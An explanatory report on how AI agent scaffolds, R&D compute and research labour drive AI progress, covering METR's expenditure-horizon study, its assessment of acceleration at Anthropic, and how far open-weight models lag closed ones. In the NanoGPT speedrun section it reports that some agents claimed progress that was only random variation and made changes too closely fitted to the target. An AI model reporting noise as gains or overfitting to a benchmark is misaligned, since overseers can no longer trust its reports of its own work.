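AI agents can now write some scaffold improvements themselves. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code of earlier scaffolds along with their scores and logs, works out why they failed, and writes a new version. The system tests each version, stores the results, and repeats. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it produced a scaffold with which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for a leading human-built scaffold. The weaker Haiku 4.5 reached 37.6%, 2.1 points above the next-best entry. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports a larger lead of 8.4 points over Codex, but notes that its comparisons with commercial products do not isolate the scaffold's effect.

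These gains are modest, though other teams had already worked hard on the same benchmark. Gains can be much larger where the starting point is poor. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model built scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49% to 76%. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full GPT-5.4 on all four, but GPT-5.4 had no scaffold.

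Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether such scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or only make it more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. They used the Meta-Harness method and ran each agent up to 128 times per task. On LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a case, a 20-billion-parameter model with an improved scaffold beat a 120-billion-parameter model with the original one by 16 points on a single try. The lead disappeared by the 11th try. After 64 tries, the small model had solved 56% of the cases at least once and the large one 60%. Most of the small model's improvement came from cases it had already solved occasionally.

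A scaffold can let an agent do more when it changes what information the model gets. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched twice with nearly the same query and never found the article about the producer, George Litto, in 128 tries. The improved scaffold used a name from the first search in its second query, found the article 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times.

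### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to compare a better scaffold with a bigger training run. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold. According to a summary of that work by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some of the techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would. LATS, a scaffold that has the model explore several courses of action and back out of bad ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

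Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP finish 30%, 45% and 60% of jobs in the same simple scaffold. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 15 points. A new scaffold takes the middle model from 45% to 54%, which is 9 points, or 0.6 of a tenfold step. The compute-equivalent gain is

10^(9/15) = 10^0.6 ≈ 4,

so the developer would otherwise have needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 9 points, the same scaffold would be worth tenfold. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the scaffold is very good or that more training would have helped little on that test.

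The unit also hides differences between tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in improved scaffolds with Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, in the original scaffold. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about four times the compute to train. On a single try, the small model did better overall, so the improved scaffolds helped more than the fourfold increase in training compute. On the hard questions the large model stayed ahead, so the scaffolds helped less than the extra compute. With 128 tries per hard question, the scaffolds made almost no difference. The small model solved 71% to 73% of the hard questions at least once in the improved scaffolds and 71% in the original, while the large model solved 78%.

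Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out running costs. A scaffold that makes five attempts at every job may match a model trained with four times the compute, but its users pay for all five attempts.

### Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models get better. Some evidence fits this. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that the scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the drop, since OpenHands removed 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer one's.

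However, the figure for the older model may be wrong. It depends on a mini-SWE-agent run with a reported score of 52.8%, and Bulut discarded that run because its task-by-task file marks about 90% of the tasks as unsolved.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode barely helped the early R1, helped the middle generations more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. R1 may have been too weak to use OpenCode's extra features, and V4-Pro may have been good enough not to need them.

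On ProgramBench and another benchmark of open-ended work, the trend was the opposite. OpenCode helped weaker models little, and only newer models gained from it consistently. Developers have trained their models heavily on software repair, so the models may already have learned what a scaffold would add there. Building a whole program is a newer and harder task, and stronger models can use the extra tools.

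Results on other tasks are mixed about whether weaker models gain more from scaffolds, sometimes within the same data. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% without a scaffold to 38.5% with its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 60% to 68%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which started at 10%, gained 15 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. Stronger models depended less on the scaffold when tasks counted as successes with at least 80% of the credit (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only perfect results counted (+0.16). *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models of up to 4.7 billion parameters and found that the apparent trend depended on which scaffolds it compared.

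As models improve, the gains from scaffolds seem to shrink on the kinds of work the models have been trained to do, but scaffolds can still help with the new problems that come up in harder work.

Developers can speed up the first process by training models inside their scaffolds, but it is unclear how much a model can absorb this way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies this by training a model to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size. The imitator might fail because the scaffolded model can do more than any model of that size can alone. Or it might succeed only by reasoning for longer, in which case it would no longer need the scaffold but would still need the extra compute at run time.

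### Unequal budgets

A scaffold can look better than it is because it uses more compute. On SWE-bench Pro with Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode scored 2.7 points higher than mini-SWE-agent but sent the model nearly twice as much text per task (1.5 million tokens compared with 0.8 million). With Qwen3-Max, it scored 6 points higher and sent almost three times as much text. Hu and colleagues did not test giving mini-SWE-agent a second try at each task, which with Qwen3.7-Max would have used about as many tokens as one OpenCode run.

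The bias can also hide a scaffold's merits. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored about the same as mini-SWE-agent but used 37% fewer prompt tokens. A table of scores would leave out this saving, which lowers the customer's bill. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to a factor of 40, while success rates with the same model differed by no more than 8 points. In HAL, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that some specialised scaffolds reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the price. Others did better than the general one, but only by using many more tokens.

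Researchers can deal with this by setting a fixed budget, but the choice of budget affects the result. *Turbo Harness* (2026) sets a tighter limit than the usual 250 steps on SWE-bench Verified so that extra steps cannot make up for bad guidance. A tight limit may underrate a scaffold that starts slowly and does well later. METR worried that its budget of 8 million tokens had held back Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so it repeated the test with 32 million and found that the time horizon hardly changed.

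More spending does not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the problems in one part of LongHarness Bench when it answered them directly, and none when it worked through the OpenCode scaffold. Several of the more expensive configurations in that study scored lower than cheaper ones.

### The expenditure horizon

A better approach is to measure an agent's results at many levels of spending. In July 2026, METR proposed summarising the resulting curve by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

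METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. To estimate what progress costs when people do the work, it interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind each record. It estimated that a 1% cut in training time took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve the record from March 2026. The money paid for the agents' tokens and for experiments on up to 32 graphics chips.

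GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvements. The progress they reported was random variation in training time. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did find real improvements, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.3%, as much as people would have for the same money. By the end of its run it had reached only about 1.5%, while people would have reached about 4% for $10,000.

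The agents fall behind because their returns diminish as spending rises, while people's progress stayed close to proportional to the money spent. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $2,500 to $5,000. METR's explanation is that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest as too closely fitted to the target.

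The dollar figures are rough. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR expects that a better scaffold would have made the same improvements cheaper, because the agents ran many wasteful experiments, but would not have raised the final speed-up much.

Newer models may do much better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the results leave out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. If agents' returns eventually stop falling faster than people's, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon.

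### The price of a fixed capability

Agents' results rise slowly with spending, but the price of a given result has fallen very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

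The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. A reader of their article raised the opposite concern, that AI companies sell below cost and investors pay the difference.

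Inference costs appear to fall faster for programming, but the estimates are less certain. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives three halving times for one coding benchmark, ranging from 1.0 to 2.4 months depending on the method used to fit the trend. Over a year, costs would fall 30-fold at the slowest of these rates and 3,000-fold at the fastest.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but finds that the cost of running a benchmark on the latest models has stayed flat or risen. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer, and users spend the savings on harder tasks.

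The important figure for agents is the cost per hour of human work they replace. If an agent's time horizon triples but a job of that length costs nine times as much to run, each hour costs three times what it did before. Ord asked METR for its cost data to see whether the hourly cost was rising or falling, and METR told him the comparison was harder than it sounded. One difficulty is that METR gives agents generous budgets. Quadrupling the budget made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, so METR can spend far more on a task than the task requires.

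### Who gains from scaffolds and who gains from spending

A good scaffold is easy to copy. Several of the best are open source, and Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026. A competitor does not need the whole program, since the few parts in NanoHarness produced about 80% of the improvement that Claude Code did. Small developers may gain the most, because a scaffold can bring a cheap model up to the level of a more expensive one on routine work. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes agents that cost 90% less because an automatic process adapted the scaffold to a small model. The process worked best when a frontier model ran it, but the developer needs that model only while building the scaffold.

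Gundlach, Brown and colleagues nevertheless expect scaffolds to favour large companies. They argue that improving scaffolds will take more and more compute, and that a company like Anthropic can develop its model and scaffold together in a way that outsiders cannot reproduce. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one HAL benchmark. But METR found no advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so any benefit from developing the two together does not yet appear in every test.

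Large run-time budgets are much harder to copy. A small company can afford one $10,000 run like METR's, but keeping a thousand such agents at work all year would cost about $730 million. Waiting for token prices to fall helps less with research than with ordinary jobs, where tokens make up most of the cost. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. If they make up 80% of a $10,000 budget, a 13-fold drop in token prices lowers the total only to about $8,150, because the chips for the experiments still cost $8,000.

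## Why algorithmic progress itself uses compute

Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will improve a model, so they have to train models with and without it and compare the results. The compute used for these trials, called R&D compute, does not count toward the finished model's training total. Some of the progress that analysts credit to algorithms therefore also depended on compute.

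### From an idea to a full training run

Suppose Alder, a fictional company that makes a coding agent, is preparing a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers have 200 ideas, such as a new optimizer setting or a stricter data filter. They first train a small model with each idea and compare it with a small model trained the usual way. They test the best 20 ideas in medium-sized trials, and the best four of those in large ones. The three that still help go into the full run.

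| Stage | Trials | FLOP per trial | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Medium | 20 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Large | 4 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

The trials take about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 42% as much as the full run, and the four large ones account for 95% of that. Alder would probably need more in practice. Researchers have to repeat trials because random variation between runs can be larger than the gain from a small improvement. They also have to test ideas together because the savings from different methods overlap.

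The small trials in this procedure can miss scale-dependent methods, whose benefit grows with the size of the run. For example, a small trial would have shown little of the benefit of the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and text. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is another example. According to Epoch AI, researchers did not immediately see its benefits when it appeared in 2019 because they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Developers later used it in large models such as PaLM and Falcon. If Alder skipped small trials and tested all 200 ideas at 10^24 FLOP, it would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times as much as the full run.

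Researchers can use less compute by testing a method at several small sizes and extending the trend. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this kind of work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, discusses in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* how the company reduces uncertainty before it commits the compute. But trends from small runs are of little use for predicting problems that arise only in large ones.

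### How developers divide their compute

An Epoch AI analysis cited by Whitfill and colleagues found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training uses about a tenth of the compute for experiments and training combined. At that ratio, a developer uses nine times as much compute on research as on training the models it releases. That helps explain how Kaplan could call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research on the same day that Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had taken to train.

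AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. These figures don't show how much of the spending goes to research.

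Anthropic has begun to publish some of the missing information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate their compute, and how well people oversee the agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's figures, which the company expects to change if developers agree to slow down. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

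Smaller companies have far less compute to divide. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

### A formula for research output

How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how compute and researchers' work combine. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, offers a simple formula:

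speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Doubling "labour" here means that everyone at the company does everything twice as fast, including thinking, writing code and holding meetings. Hiring twice as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate and would often work on the same problems. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed.

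If Alder doubles its labour and keeps the same chips, it progresses 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If its methods had been improving sixfold a year, they would now improve about 14-fold a year. Suppose instead that Alder's labour stays the same, and its competitor Birch has equally good and fast researchers but a tenth of the R&D compute. Birch then progresses at 0.1^0.45 = 35% of Alder's speed. Its own research would make its methods only 1.9 times as efficient in a year, and it would need almost three years to make the discoveries that Alder makes in one.

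Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input. The results for Birch change a lot over that range:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Alder's speed with doubled labour | Birch's speed relative to Alder's | Labour Birch would need to keep up with Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.62× | 50% | 2.7× |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.46× | 35% | 6.6× |
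| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.23× | 20% | 215× |

The last figure is only an illustration, because Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

### Whether labour can replace compute

With this formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. A hundredfold increase in labour would make progress 12.6 times as fast without a single extra experiment running at once. Other formulas set a ceiling. One with the same weights is

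speed = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute),

where both inputs start at 1. For a doubling of labour, this gives 1.38, close to the 1.46 above. But a tenfold increase gives only 2.0, compared with 3.5, and even unlimited labour cannot raise the speed above 2.2. Birch would start at 20% of Alder's speed and could never get above 22%, however good its researchers were.

So the formulas give nearly the same predictions for the moderate changes that researchers can observe, but not for the large ones that matter most. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the resulting disagreement among experts. Some expect AI systems to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, in a loop that compresses several years of progress into one. Others expect the loop to stall because ideas get harder to find or research needs more chips.

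Scale-dependent methods are a reason to expect a limit on how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. If only large trials can reveal the best ideas, a faster researcher spends more time waiting for those trials. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who describes something similar, being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

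A good idea can, however, save many experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one idea from Brunborg cut training time about sixfold, while METR's agents ran many experiments but fell behind people once they ran out of good ideas. Both examples involve very small models, for which trials take little compute, so they do not show that ideas could replace the large trials a frontier developer needs.

Estimates of labour's exponent also conflict. Ho and Whitfill put it at about 0.67 for OpenAI. Tadepalli points out that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. A company could help resolve this by giving similar research teams different chip budgets and comparing what they find, but the budgets would have to differ widely for the results to distinguish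 the two formulas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI agents now do part of the labour. The most detailed outside study of their effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of its access as unprecedented, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

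METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

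When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic also credited the gains of Mythos Preview to human research, not AI assistance. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it soon could.

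Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's contribution.

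How much of the acceleration comes from AI matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

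### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out the increase in research labour that it implies. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if AI doubles the overall pace through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and R&D compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the increase has to be about tenfold by now.

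This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, but other evidence points to smaller gains:

- Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, when the company was reporting a fourfold gain in productivity.
- Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that it implies researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.
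- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The last figure comes from a pilot with a single task, and it compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger. Still, if the true gain in labour is nearer threefold than tenfold, AI labour alone cannot explain a doubling of Anthropic's pace.

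### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that the missing contribution is R&D compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so extra chips become more valuable. One researcher METR interviewed said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work.

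If chips cost the same however many Anthropic uses, and AI makes its researchers *K* times as fast, Anthropic should also use *K* times as much R&D compute. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then becomes

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. AI's own share falls to 44%, R&D compute gets 36%, and the remaining 20% still has no explanation.

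The weakest assumption is that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and customers, and each batch may cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. For AI to get 80% of what labour and compute contributed together, R&D compute must have grown by a factor of only about *K*^0.3. If researchers became four times as fast, Anthropic would have increased R&D compute 1.5-fold when the best response was to increase it fourfold. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a company so concerned with allocating compute would still be this far from the best allocation after a year.

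This argument concerns what Anthropic should have done, and public spending figures don't settle what it did. Anthropic's total compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but much of that growth was needed just to maintain the old pace of progress, because ideas kept getting harder to find. R&D compute can explain the acceleration only if it began to grow faster. A yearly series of Anthropic's R&D compute would show whether it did.

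Part of the disagreement may also come from how METR and Tadepalli assign credit. Suppose AI doubles labour and the company doubles R&D compute, making algorithmic progress twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.37 times. The acceleration would therefore be 63% smaller without the AI and 54% smaller without the extra compute. These figures add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited the added compute to AI because it became worth buying only once AI could supply the ideas. That would be a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened without AI, but it would be little help in estimating what would happen if Anthropic could not get more chips.

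### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues studied that second case in 2025, for agents in particular. In their model, an agent's time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*. A tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Efficiency, *A*, improves through experiments, but ideas also get harder to find. Over time this leads to

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

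where λ measures how much more experiments speed up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a ratio of 0.95, the figure that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, fourfold yearly growth in experimental compute would make methods about 3.7 times as efficient each year. If the growth in compute for training and experiments halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

The researchers checked one part of their model on two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods at different sizes. The relation between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off for the largest sizes. The researchers call this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

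OpenAI projects that compute will grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. If it does, agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

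These dates already look too late. *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings longer. Even at the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, agents would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, around when the projected slowdown starts.

The main result depends on the assumption that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop driven by AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human labour, using an exponent of 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference despite its large exponent because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

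AI could change that by multiplying researchers' output. By the same formula, if growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. No company can hire that fast. The tenfold gain from AI that Cotra infers for Anthropic would be enough for a little over a year. After that, AI would have to keep multiplying researchers' output about 6.7-fold a year, and even that would not work if there is a ceiling on what labour can do with fixed compute.

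### How far the choice is a false one

The choice between algorithms and compute is largely a false one when explaining past progress, because developing algorithms also takes compute. The earlier split was 56% for algorithms and 44% for training compute. By Greenblatt's exponents, R&D compute accounts for 45% of the algorithms' share, assuming it grew as fast as labour. Training and R&D compute together would then account for about 69% of progress, and labour for 31%.

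AI agents do a growing share of the labour, and they run on chips too. When an agent writes the code for an experiment, it uses inference compute that Alder could have used to run another experiment or serve a customer. A developer with plenty of chips can increase both inputs in the formula, while Birch has to choose between using its chips to run agents that think of ideas and using them to test those ideas.

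The distinction still matters to anyone deciding which compute to count or limit, because a developer could keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP while using a much larger amount of R&D compute to improve its methods. It also matters to a company that copies methods instead of discovering them. Alder used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to find which three of its 200 ideas work. If Alder publishes those three, or an employee takes them to a new job, Birch can use them without repeating the 197 failures.

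## How quickly followers catch up, and by what routes

Even if Birch can copy every method Alder discovers, it will reach each level of capability after Alder does. Estimates of this delay for the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, range from about two to ten months. These estimates are based on different tests and do not all measure the same kind of delay.

### Looking back and looking ahead

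A follower's backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. Its forward-looking lag is the time it will need to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which matched several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025. The 4.3-month gap was R1's backward-looking lag in January and also the forward-looking lag in September, though nobody could have measured it then.

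The two lags differ when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder's agent gains 10 points a year on some index until January 2026 and 20 points a year after that, while Birch's gains 10 points a year throughout.

| | Alder's score | Birch's score | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 110 | 105 | 6 months | 6 months |
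| July 2026 | 120 | 110 | 6 months | 12 months |
| January 2027 | 130 | 115 | 9 months | 18 months |

By July 2026, Birch is twice as many points behind and needs a year to reach Alder's current score, but its backward-looking lag is still six months. That lag starts to grow only when Birch reaches the scores from Alder's faster period. If Birch had also sped up six months after Alder did, both lags would have stayed at six months.

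Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, behind the best closed models. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year. At that rate, they would need about seven months, rather than four, to gain 8 points.

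### The lag in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model had matched its score.

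By 3 December, the lags were 93 and 177 days. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so a lag measured just after a release looks shorter than one measured just before the next. Measured at release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026, with no clear trend.

The date of measurement also helps explain why estimates for cybersecurity differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). On a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), and counting to that date gives a lag of four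 to five months instead of six to seven.

That is close to what two government bodies found for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the underlying report as partly advocacy. METR had also tested few Chinese models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the latest one METR had tested at the time was Kimi K2, from November 2025.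 Its horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but some followers keep their models closed. Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that it tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

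*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each target and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

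The likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. The researchers guess that the lag on real work is even longer, because large closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from actual use. But some of the difference could have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make the models perform slightly worse. On two sets of private benchmarks, closed developers may have had some access to the questions, which would also make the lag look longer than it is.

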